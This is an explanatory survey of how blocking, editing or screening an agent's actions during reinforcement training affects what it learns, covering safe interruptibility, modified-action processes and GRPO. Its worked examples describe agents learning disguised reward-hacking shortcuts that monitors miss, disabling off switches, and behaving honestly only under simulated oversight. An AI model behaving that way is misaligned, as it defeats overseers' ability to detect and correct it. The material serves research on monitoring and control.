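# How blocking, editing or quarantining an agent's actions shapes what the agent learns

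## Where a monitor can step into a training run

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule assigns numbers to the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The agent has to try actions to learn how well they score, and some of them are dangerous or dishonest. For example, a robot may swing its arm into a bystander, or a coding model may overwrite the tests that check its code. Trainers therefore often add a monitor, which judges the agent's actions and can trigger an intervention. The monitor can be a person, a fixed rule, a classifier or a second AI model.

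An intervention limits the immediate damage, but it also changes the record from which the agent learns. Suppose a supervisor takes the wheel whenever a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb. If the training record shows only that the car stayed on the road, nothing in it trains the car to stop drifting. If the record includes a penalty for every takeover, training discourages the drift, but it also favours any kind of drifting that the supervisor misses.

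### Learning from reward

In the standard vocabulary, as used in the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy is the rule, usually a neural network here, that the agent uses to choose actions. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action, and the environment then produces a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. A rollout is the record of one attempt at a task, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, often with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

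Rewards can arrive long after the actions that led to them, so most algorithms rely on estimates. The value V(s) is the expected return from situation s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it does than the policy's average from that point. Suppose a coding agent passes the tests on a problem 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The value of the starting point is then 0.4, so an attempt that passes has an estimated advantage of +0.6 and one that fails has −0.4.

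Value-learning algorithms estimate Q for each situation and action, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, a standard example, corrects its estimate after every step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, η is a small step size, and the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the old estimate. Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. When a monitor can alter that next action, this difference between the two methods can determine whether an override affects what the agent learns.

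Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, runs the policy, computes the return G that followed each action, subtracts a baseline b, and moves the network's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s. The update makes the action more likely when G exceeds the baseline b and less likely when G falls below it. If the baseline is V(s), then G − b estimates the advantage. So if a monitor lowers the reward of a bad rollout but leaves it above the baseline, training still makes the bad behaviour more common, only more slowly.

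Algorithms also differ in whose behaviour they can learn from. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the behaviour policy, which chose the actions in the data, from the target policy, which the algorithm is improving. If the two are identical, the method is on-policy, as with Sarsa and REINFORCE. If they may differ, it is off-policy, as with Q-learning, which can learn from the logs of an older policy or a different system. When a monitor swaps one action for another, the data no longer come from the agent's policy alone, even in a run that its developers would describe as on-policy. Knowing that an algorithm is classed as on-policy is also not enough to predict how it will respond to these overrides. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that one version of Sarsa responds just as Q-learning does, while another version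 does not.

For language models, a common policy-gradient method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of 16 answers pass and earn 1 while the other ten fail and earn 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing answer −0.77. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token (word or word fragment) in an answer carries the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within it. The group mean replaces a learned value function, typically a second network about as large as the policy. Because each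 answer is compared only with other answers in its group, developers tend to sample many answers per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025); *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Two further terms restrain the update, one by capping the gain from any single large change and one by penalising distance from a reference model. Later large-scale systems such as *DAPO* (2025) start from the same advantage formula. An intervention on one answer therefore affects the others, because changing its reward or removing it from the group shifts the mean and with it the advantage of every other answer to that question.

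### One step, in order

Suppose a coding agent is working through a series of commands, and its policy chooses one that would overwrite the test file. With a monitor in the loop, the step runs as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action. Nothing has happened yet outside the agent.
2. The monitor judges the proposal and either flags it or lets it pass. It makes errors both ways. Its recall is the share of bad actions it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good actions it flags by mistake.
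3. An action takes effect in the environment. It may be the proposal, a substitute or nothing at all.
4. The agent observes a result. For a language model this is text that joins its working context, such as the output of the command or a notice of refusal.
5. The training software writes a record of the step, with an action, an observation and a reward.
6. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the records it has received, usually after many rollouts.

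The order varies between systems. A monitor may read only the finished rollout, after every action has taken effect, and a human reviewer may reach a verdict days after the training update. In a single-answer task, such as a maths question, the answer is both a single action and the whole rollout, so flagging the action also flags the rollout.

Reward usually affects a language model only through the weight update after an attempt, whereas a refusal message appears in the model's context and can change what the agent does next in the same rollout. A trainer can send either signal without the other.

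### Five settings that describe an intervention

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave an early general account of how a monitor can intervene in training. It places a program under human control between the agent and its environment. The program can change the actions that reach the environment, the states the agent sees and the rewards it gets, separately or in any combination. One of the paper's examples is a grid of squares with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program sends no action to the environment, reports to the agent that it is still in its old square, and delivers a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a person intervened, and its observations are the same as if the grid had a wall there and a large penalty for walking into it.

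Abel and colleagues wanted a scheme that would work with any learner, so their program treats the agent as a black box and does not control how it processes its inputs. Trainers who run the learning algorithm themselves can also choose which action to attribute the reward to and whether to use the record in the update. Together with the executed action, the reward and the observation, these choices make five settings.

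The executed action has received the most attention in robotics. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods with hard safety guarantees by how they change this action. Action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe proposal, either at random or using a failsafe controller. Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal, which requires a way to measure the distance between actions. Action masking removes the unsafe options before the agent chooses, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same. The guarantees depend on a conservative model of the physical system, with which the check may reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one. A classifier that checks a language model's output has no such guarantee.

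Assigning credit means choosing which action the update will make more or less likely based on the reward. After an override, the credit can go to either the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed, and this choice can reverse what the agent learns.

Trainers can leave the reward unchanged, subtract a penalty from it, or replace it with another number. How much a penalty matters depends on what else the agent can earn. In the lava grid, the −200 penalty is far larger than the +1 reward for reaching the goal. In a coding environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the standard penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution, so a penalised success scored close to an ordinary failure.

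The agent's observations determine whether it can tell that the monitor intervened. The agent may see the true result of its own action, the result of an action the monitor substituted, an explicit refusal, or a false observation, such as the unchanged square in the lava grid.

The last setting is whether, and when, the record enters training. Wong and colleagues describe one way to leave a record out under GRPO, which is to exclude a flagged rollout from the group's mean and standard deviation and set its contribution to the policy gradient to zero. How long a record can wait depends on the algorithm. An off-policy learner can store it until a reviewer has cleared it. An on-policy learner is meant to train on data from the current policy, so a slow review either delays the run or returns records from an outdated policy.

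The table describes the main interventions in these terms.

| Intervention | Executed action | Action that gets the credit | Reward | What the agent observes | Entry into training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | The monitor's substitute | Proposed or executed, by the trainers' choice | Usually whatever the substitute earned | The substitute's result, without notice | At once |
| Visible denial | None, or a safe default | Usually the proposed action | Usually zero or a penalty | A refusal message, a penalty or both | At once |
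| Screening | The proposed action | None | No effect on the update | The ordinary result | Never, unless a further check clears the rollout |
| Delayed review | The proposed action | The proposed action | The task reward, open to later correction | The ordinary result; any verdict comes later | After the review, or before it with a correction to follow |

Screening is one form of quarantine, which keeps a flagged action from taking effect, or a flagged rollout from training, unless something clears it. Real systems do not always fit in one row. The lava grid penalizes the agent, as a visible denial does, but gives it no notice, as with a silent edit. Wong and colleagues penalize answers that the environment has already run and graded, so the penalties refuse nothing, although they affect the update much as a denial would. In such cases the five settings describe the system better than the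 label does.

### What the agent may learn

Monitored training can end in several ways. The agent may learn the intended behaviour and do the task properly whether or not a monitor is present. It may learn evasion, still doing the unwanted thing but in a way the monitor misses. It may learn reliance, leaving safety to the monitor and behaving worse once the monitor is gone. Or it may be indifferent to the monitor and propose exactly what it would have learned to propose without any intervention.

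Langlois and Everitt attribute evasion to the learning objective. Some objectives encourage an agent to seek situations where overrides constrain it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. Others also encourage it to choose actions, or even shape its policy's internal structure, so that the monitor does not react. Wong and colleagues define evasion in a way that is easier to measure, as a model learning to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy.

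In a small experiment by Langlois and Everitt, different learning algorithms learned very different policies in the same environment. An agent chose between performing a task in simulation and performing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 and 3. Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor replaced the agent's real action with an abort, which gave a reward of −3. Q-learning chose reality and attempted the exploit even though the supervisor kept catching it. One version of Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. An evolution strategy, a method that tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, learned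 to be honest in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the full 3. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 of its training runs, and none of them learned to complete the task honestly in reality.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable to the others, even though it earned less, because an agent that openly keeps attempting the exploit shows the overseer that the reward is faulty. This is a fair argument about training, where someone is looking at the flags, but it is weaker for deployment without the supervisor, where the same policy would carry out the exploit.

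Indifference and reliance are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent does more harm without its monitor. They differ in what the agent would have learned if it had never had one. Suppose a supervisor brakes for a car before every collision. Without the supervisor, the car would have learned to brake from crashing, so if it never learns to brake, it has come to rely on the supervisor. A coding agent that still tries to overwrite the tests after hundreds of refusals may not be relying on its monitor, because it would have learned the same habit without one.

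Counting flags will not distinguish the intended behaviour from evasion, because both would lower the flag rate.

### A running example

A simplified coding task makes the incentives easy to compute. On each try, the agent can attempt the problem honestly, which succeeds with probability 0.4. It can take an open shortcut by overwriting the tests in plain view, which always succeeds. Or it can take a disguised shortcut, which is harder to spot but succeeds with probability 0.9. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both shortcuts are reward hacking, because they earn reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

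| Behaviour | Chance of earning 1 | Chance of a flag | Average reward without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.40 | 5% | 0.40 |
| Open shortcut | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Disguised shortcut | 0.90 | 20% | 0.90 |

Flags are independent of success. Among honest attempts, for example, the monitor flags 5% of those that pass and 5% of those that fail.

The figures are invented but close to measured ones. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a small language model could earn full reward by redefining the function that runs the tests, and it was solving roughly 35% of the problems honestly when this trick emerged. Before training, the best of four language-model judges flagged 87% of the hacked answers and 4.7% of the others, while another judge caught 67% with a false positive rate of 3.5%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, caught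 51% with a false positive rate of 9.6%. Loosening its threshold raised recall to 88%, but it then flagged 40% of the acceptable answers. A monitor with 90% recall on open shortcuts and 5% false alarms is therefore good by current standards. The 20% recall on disguised shortcuts represents the kind of weakness that Wong and colleagues found a model can learn to exploit during training.

Without a monitor, training comes to favour the open shortcut because it earns the highest average reward. Suppose the policy begins with 80% honest attempts, 10% open shortcuts and 10% disguised shortcuts. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.51. Shortcuts make up a fifth of the attempts but 37% of the successes. With the average reward as the baseline, an honest attempt has an average advantage of −0.11, an open shortcut +0.49 and a disguised shortcut +0.39. Individual honest successes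 still get a positive advantage, but there are too few of them to make up for the failures, so the policy-gradient update shifts the policy towards both shortcuts.

The baseline rises as the open shortcut becomes more common. At 80% open shortcuts and 10% of each alternative, the average reward is 0.93. The open shortcut's advantage has shrunk to +0.07, the disguised shortcut's has turned slightly negative at −0.03, and the honest attempt's is −0.53. So the disguised shortcut becomes more common early on, then less common once the average reward passes 0.90. These changes require the policy to produce a shortcut at least occasionally, since an update can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some rollout.

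The disguised shortcut stays 0.50 ahead of honest work throughout. An intervention that only makes the open shortcut not worth taking would therefore push the agent towards the disguised one. Honest work comes out ahead only if the intervention brings both shortcuts below what an honest attempt earns after losses from the monitor's mistaken flags.

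## Choosing which action gets the credit after an override

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses the example of a warehouse robot to show how a well-meant intervention can distort learning. The robot can stay indoors and sort boxes, which earns 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and brings it inside to keep it dry, so the trip earns nothing. Because these shutdowns enter the training data as if they were part of the job, going out earns only 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from its average earnings will stay indoors.

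Whether an override has this effect depends on which action gets the credit and on whether the algorithm's estimates of future reward include later overrides.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts. A function I gives the situations in which an interruption starts, an interruption policy π_INT supplies the actions during it, and a number θ between 0 and 1 is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button. The executed action in situation s then comes from the mixture

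θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s),

where π is the base policy, which the agent follows when nobody interrupts it. The base policy is safely interruptible if it becomes optimal, in the long run, for a world in which nobody will ever interrupt again. This has to hold for every choice of I and π_INT, with θ rising towards 1 as training goes on. Such an agent has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

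*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" in a broader, more recent sense, to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Engineers can secure the controls by building them outside the agent's reasoning loop, as the document recommends. Safe interruptibility concerns what the agent learns when operators use them. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley with which Armstrong was affiliated, described safe interruptibility as one piece of corrigibility, the property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it.

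Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and require only that interruptions not bias the agent away from it. If the reward function is flawed, the same property prevents interruptions from correcting what the agent learns from it. They also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown. An agent ought to prepare for these by leaving its work in good order, but it has no reason to do so if it acts as though it will never be interrupted.

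### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

When Q-learning credits the executed action, interruptions change which estimates it updates and how often. They don't change the update targets, which are always calculated using the best available next action. If the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, the estimates converge to the same values as they would without interruptions.

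Sarsa's target depends on the action the agent actually takes next, so if an interruption forces a low-value action, that value lowers the estimate for the previous step. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this can bias learning, using an example with two states. In the starting state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and moves it to the other state. There, a earns 1 again, but an interruption can force b, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing a is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, and always choosing b in the starting state is worth 1.8. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, the value of choosing a drops below 1.75, and Sarsa settles on b, so the agent learns to stay out of the state where people can interrupt it.

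Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimates using a fresh next action drawn from the base policy, whatever the interruption made the agent do. Its estimates converge to the same values as Q-learning's. They also prove a version of the result for an idealised, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, so general intelligence does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

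### The monitor has to let some actions through

These proofs require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, even though interruptions keep preventing some actions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions. One of their schedules sets both the agent's rate of random exploration and its chance of ignoring the button to a constant divided by the square root of the number of visits to the situation. If the constant is 1, the agent ignores one press in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. The schedule covers the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, but a failure rate of one in ten is too high for a button meant to prevent a disaster.

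If the monitor always blocks an action in some situation, the agent never observes the result, so its estimate of the action's value never changes there. An agent with an optimistic starting estimate would keep proposing the action indefinitely, while one with a pessimistic estimate would look well behaved without having learned anything about the action. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, looks for restrictions that avoid this problem by depending on how the agent reached a situation. On a four-by-four grid, a ban on two consecutive moves to the right still lets the agent move right from any square it can reach by another route. But a rule that permits a move to the right only after two moves up makes moving right impossible in the lower two rows. Chen gives an exact condition for when a restriction preserves the optimal policy,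 but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment.

Overrides cause further complications when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate, which stops Adam from slowing them both down. Interruptions don't affect Q-learning if each agent sees and evaluates the joint action of all agents. This guarantee fails if each agent evaluates only its own actions, because interruptions to the other agents then look like changes in the environment.

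El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the guarantee by telling every agent when an interruption has occurred and deleting those steps from the data. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted histories can introduce a bias. Deletion is harmless if the chance of an interruption depends only on the situation and the chosen actions. But if interruptions follow one particular outcome, deleting those steps removes that outcome from the data, and the agent learns that it never happens.

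### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

A supervisor may do more than check one action at a time. It may run the agent in a simulator before letting it act, or inspect the activations inside its network. Langlois and Everitt cover such cases with the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P_S(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ. Their model adds an action-selection function,

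P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Setting P_A equal to π(a | s) recovers the ordinary process. Because the function takes the entire policy as its input, what the agent would do in one state can determine whether the supervisor overrides it in another. The model also describes changes that nobody intended, such as faulty motors, errors from compressing a network, or damage the agent does to itself.

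Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own rule the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. They then compare four objectives that different algorithms pursue. Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest expected return, overrides included. The other three use an equation of the form

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

with a the executed action, and choose the action with the highest Q. They differ in the next action a′. Bellman optimality uses the best available action, the virtual policy value uses one drawn from π, and the empirical policy value uses one drawn from P_A. Without overrides all four objectives lead to an optimal policy, but with overrides they come apart.

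| Objective | Example of a learner | Policy it yields | Seeks states with less constraining overrides | Shapes the policy to avoid overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | Optimal with the overrides in place | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Optimal for a world without overrides | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Optimal for a world without overrides | No | No |
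| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Allows for later overrides but ignores one on the current action | Yes | No |

P_A does not appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or the virtual policy value, so their solutions are the same as in the ordinary process. Virtual Sarsa makes the same correction as Safe-Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is the ordinary Sarsa algorithm.

The last two columns show the incentives behind evasion. Langlois and Everitt call the pull towards less constrained states an adversarial state incentive, and the pull towards policies that escape modification at the current step an adversarial policy incentive. Both arise only if the learned policy responds to P_A. They trace this response in a causal diagram, where the two incentives differ in whether the policy's influence passes through a later state before meeting the effect of the override. *Discovering Agents*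 (2022) redraws the diagram to make clear that the agent's decision cannot depend on the result of the modification. The decision can still depend on the rule by which modifications happen, and an agent that ignores that rule generally gets less reward.

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the process without overrides, as long as every action keeps taking effect in every state. Virtual Sarsa must also reduce its random exploration over time. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, which they sometimes don't. In one counterexample, stopping the episode earns 2, while continuing earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor steps in only if the policy always continues, and then forces an action worth −2. As long as the policy sometimes stops, continuing is worth at least 2.8, which is more than stopping.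 Once the policy always continues, the value of continuing falls to −0.8, which is less than stopping, so no policy is the best response to its own values.

### Four learners and a supervisor that simulates them

These differences explain the results of the earlier Simulation-Oversight experiment, in which a supervisor aborts the agent's real action if its policy exploits the reward in simulation. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, the exploit earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and an abort carries a penalty of 3. 10% of the time, the environment sends the agent to the option it did not choose. The averages below use these figures and the policies each algorithm learned.

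| Learner | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, which none of them learned | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

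Q-learning credits the −3 to the abort, so the exploit in reality keeps its value of 3, which it earns on the rare occasions when it takes effect. These occasions arise because the agent explores by acting at random 10% of the time. Its policy therefore exploits the simulation about 93% of the time, and the supervisor lets the real action through in the remaining 7% of cases. Q-learning estimates that choosing reality is worth 2.8 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) and choosing simulation 1.2, but choosing reality actually loses 2.6 on average.

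Empirical Sarsa includes the coming abort when it evaluates the initial choice, so it prefers the simulation. It doesn't connect the abort with the action it would choose in reality, where it still prefers the exploit. The evolution strategy compares the total rewards of whole policies, so it can learn that behaving honestly in simulation leads to more reward in reality. It needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with the honest policy only because of how the software broke ties between equal estimates, and then learned policies that earned less reward.

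### Off switches and whisky

Experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments for testing safety properties, prompted this analysis. In the off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The path leads through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held until the episode ends at 100 steps. It can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not.

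Rainbow's result depended on which action was recorded. When the agent proposed moving left and the interruption made it move up instead, the update had to use the upward move. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation because it recorded the proposed action by default.

In their whisky-and-gold environment, a flask of whisky on the direct path to the gold gives the agent 5 extra points, and the gold gives it 50. Drinking the whisky makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, and a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule walked around it. Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests on slightly altered grids. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa was the least steady.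 Its individual runs on the off-switch task fluctuated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

None of the four algorithms got both tasks right, because none of them distinguishes the supervisor's interruption from the effect of the whisky. Both are treated as a difference between the chosen action and the executed one. An algorithm that disregards such differences evaluates the route past the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. The same problem would affect a robot that can damage its own motors.

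Trainers can avoid this problem by recording the two kinds of event differently. If the record for a drunken step contains the action the agent chose, Q-learning treats the random stumbling as part of the environment's response and learns to avoid the flask. If the record for an interrupted step contains the executed action, Q-learning continues to ignore the interruption. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state. It doesn't work for a supervisor that judges the agent by its behaviour in other states. Trainers also need to know what caused each modification, which is easy when a monitor logs its interventions and harder when a worn motor alters the action.

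Leike and colleagues attributed the split to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. The two versions of Sarsa contradict this, since both are on-policy but only one behaves like Q-learning. Off-policy learning is not enough either, since Rainbow is off-policy and still needed the right action in its records. Leike and colleagues also had to turn off one of Rainbow's standard features, which adds up rewards over several real steps before using the value estimate. With three-step sums, Rainbow soon learned to avoid the whisky, because the sums included the random steps that followed the drink. By the same reasoning, a supervisor's overrides would also affect the estimates. Predicting how an algorithm will respond therefore requires checking which action each update credits and whether overridden steps enter the estimate of what comes next.

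### The coding example with credit on the executed action

Suppose the monitor in the coding task replaces every flagged attempt with an honest one, written by a trusted program that also passes 40% of the time. The agent learns a value for each kind of attempt, and each reward is credited to the kind that the environment ran. An open shortcut gets past the monitor one time in ten. Because flags are independent of success, it always earns 1 when it gets past, so its estimated value is 1.00. A disguised shortcut gets past eight times in ten and succeeds 90% of those times, so its value is 0.90. Honest attempts earn 0.40 on average, whether the agent or the trusted program wrote them.

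These are the values the agent would have learned without a monitor. It keeps proposing the open shortcut, although 90% of those proposals never run. Disguising the shortcut would raise the agent's actual average reward per attempt from 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46 to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80, but its estimates don't reflect this gain because the algorithm never lowers the open shortcut's value when the monitor replaces that action. The monitor's recall on proposed actions stays at 90%. As in Simulation-Oversight, the flags keep exposing the faulty reward, but the agent would exploit it freely if someone removed the monitor.

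The learning also depends on the monitor missing some open shortcuts. If the monitor caught every one, none would ever run, and the estimate for the open shortcut would stay at its starting value.

### What a policy gradient learns

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, can easily be made safely interruptible. For a single decision the answer can be worked out directly. Let the policy propose u with probability π(u), let the monitor execute a with probability M(a | u), and let a earn R(a). The expected reward is

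J = Σ_u π(u) Σ_a M(a | u) R(a).

Only π depends on the network's parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = E[ R(a) ∇ log π(u) ].

Crediting the proposed action means using the REINFORCE update with the log-probability of the proposed action and the reward of the executed one. This treats the monitor as part of the environment, so the update increases the reward the agent actually earns with the monitor in place. Any proposal that gets past the monitor and earns a higher reward becomes more common.

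A harmless version of this problem arises whenever a controller limits a motor command to the range the motor can handle. The standard practice is to credit the command the policy chose, which gives a correct gradient on average. In *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, Fujita and Maeda (2018) prove that crediting the limited command with the combined probability of all the choices that lead to it gives a less noisy estimate. The same method would work for a monitor with a fixed rule. Although it credits the executed action, it still trains the policy to increase the reward earned under the monitor, so the incentive to get past the monitor remains.

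A cruder way to credit the executed action is to write it into the record as if the policy had chosen it. The expected update becomes

Σ_a π̇(a) [ R(a) − b ] ∇ log π(a),

where π̇(a) = Σ_u π(u) M(a | u) is the share of executed actions that are a, and b is the baseline. In general this is not the gradient of the reward with the monitor or of the reward without it. It reinforces whatever the monitor lets through or puts in, in proportion to how often it happens. To recover the gradient for a world without the monitor, the trainers must multiply each record by π(a)/π̇(a), which compensates for the actions that the monitor makes rarer or more common.

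The table shows these differences in the coding example. It gives the expected push on each score for a policy that keeps one adjustable score per behaviour. The policy starts with a mix of 80% honest attempts, 10% open shortcuts and 10% disguised ones, and the baseline is the average reward.

| Credit | Honest | Open shortcut | Disguised shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | −0.088 | +0.049 | +0.039 |
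| Proposed action | −0.037 | +0.001 | +0.035 |
| Executed action, unweighted | −0.042 | +0.006 | +0.036 |
| Executed action, weighted | −0.088 | +0.049 | +0.039 |

Crediting the proposed action almost removes the push towards the open shortcut and leaves most of the push towards the disguised one. Crediting the executed action without weights has nearly the same effect, for a different reason. The open shortcut gets full credit when it runs, but it runs in only 1% of all attempts, compared with 8% for the disguised shortcut. Logging the executed action is therefore not enough to give a policy gradient Q-learning's indifference to overrides. Adding the weights restores that indifference but makes training noisier, because each open shortcut that runs must count ten times.

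The correction is harder over many steps because the return that follows an action includes the effects of later overrides. Weighting only the current action therefore leaves the agent with a reason to avoid states where overrides are likely, as empirical Sarsa does. Full indifference requires either multiplying together the weights for the current step and all later steps, or separately estimating what the unmonitored policy would have earned.

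The derivation also assumes that the monitor responds only to the proposal. If it responds to the whole policy, M changes with the parameters and the gradient gains a term that REINFORCE omits. For example, in Simulation-Oversight, the update after a real episode would not reward the policy for being honest in simulation, because the simulated action is not among the recorded ones. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only in a task that made the policy's least likely actions the most likely to take effect. REINFORCE ended with an expected reward of −0.54, below Q-learning's −0.46 and far below the evolution strategy's 0.55. They showed that REINFORCE differs from the other algorithms but left a precise account to future work.

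Trainers can also credit an action that never runs. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent independently draws a separate query action from its policy, and the overseer gives an approval score to that action instead of the one that runs. If the executed action corrupts the approval, the corrupted score goes to the query action, so training does not single out the behaviour that caused the corruption.

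### Where language-model training falls

GRPO computes its update from the tokens the model generated. When a monitor swaps or blocks a command, the model's own text normally stays in the transcript, and the reward reflects what happened after the intervention. GRPO-style training therefore credits the proposed action and tends to increase the reward earned with the monitor in place. This puts GRPO with reward maximisation, except that its update lacks the term for monitors that respond to the whole policy. This classification is derived from the update rule, and neither Orseau and Armstrong nor Langlois and Everitt state it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the updates but not their direction for any one question. The coding agent would therefore drift towards the disguised shortcut, which earns 0.80 under the monitor, rather than the open one, which earns 0.46.

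Training on a transcript in which the monitor's command replaces the model's would be executed credit without weighting. GRPO's probability ratio compares the current model with the slightly older one that generated the data, so it does not correct for the monitor's edits. Putting the true probability of the executed action into that ratio would not help much, because GRPO caps the gain from large ratios. An open shortcut with a weight of ten and a positive advantage would exceed the cap and contribute nothing to the update.

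The nearest experimental support is A2C's use of the button in the off-switch environment. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt the gridworlds as text for language models and trained models with GRPO on four of them, but not on the off-switch task. They tested that task only on models without further training, and one result shows that a high score need not mean a model has learned to be indifferent to interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had misread the map. It took the interruption cell for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that the object "must have been picked up."

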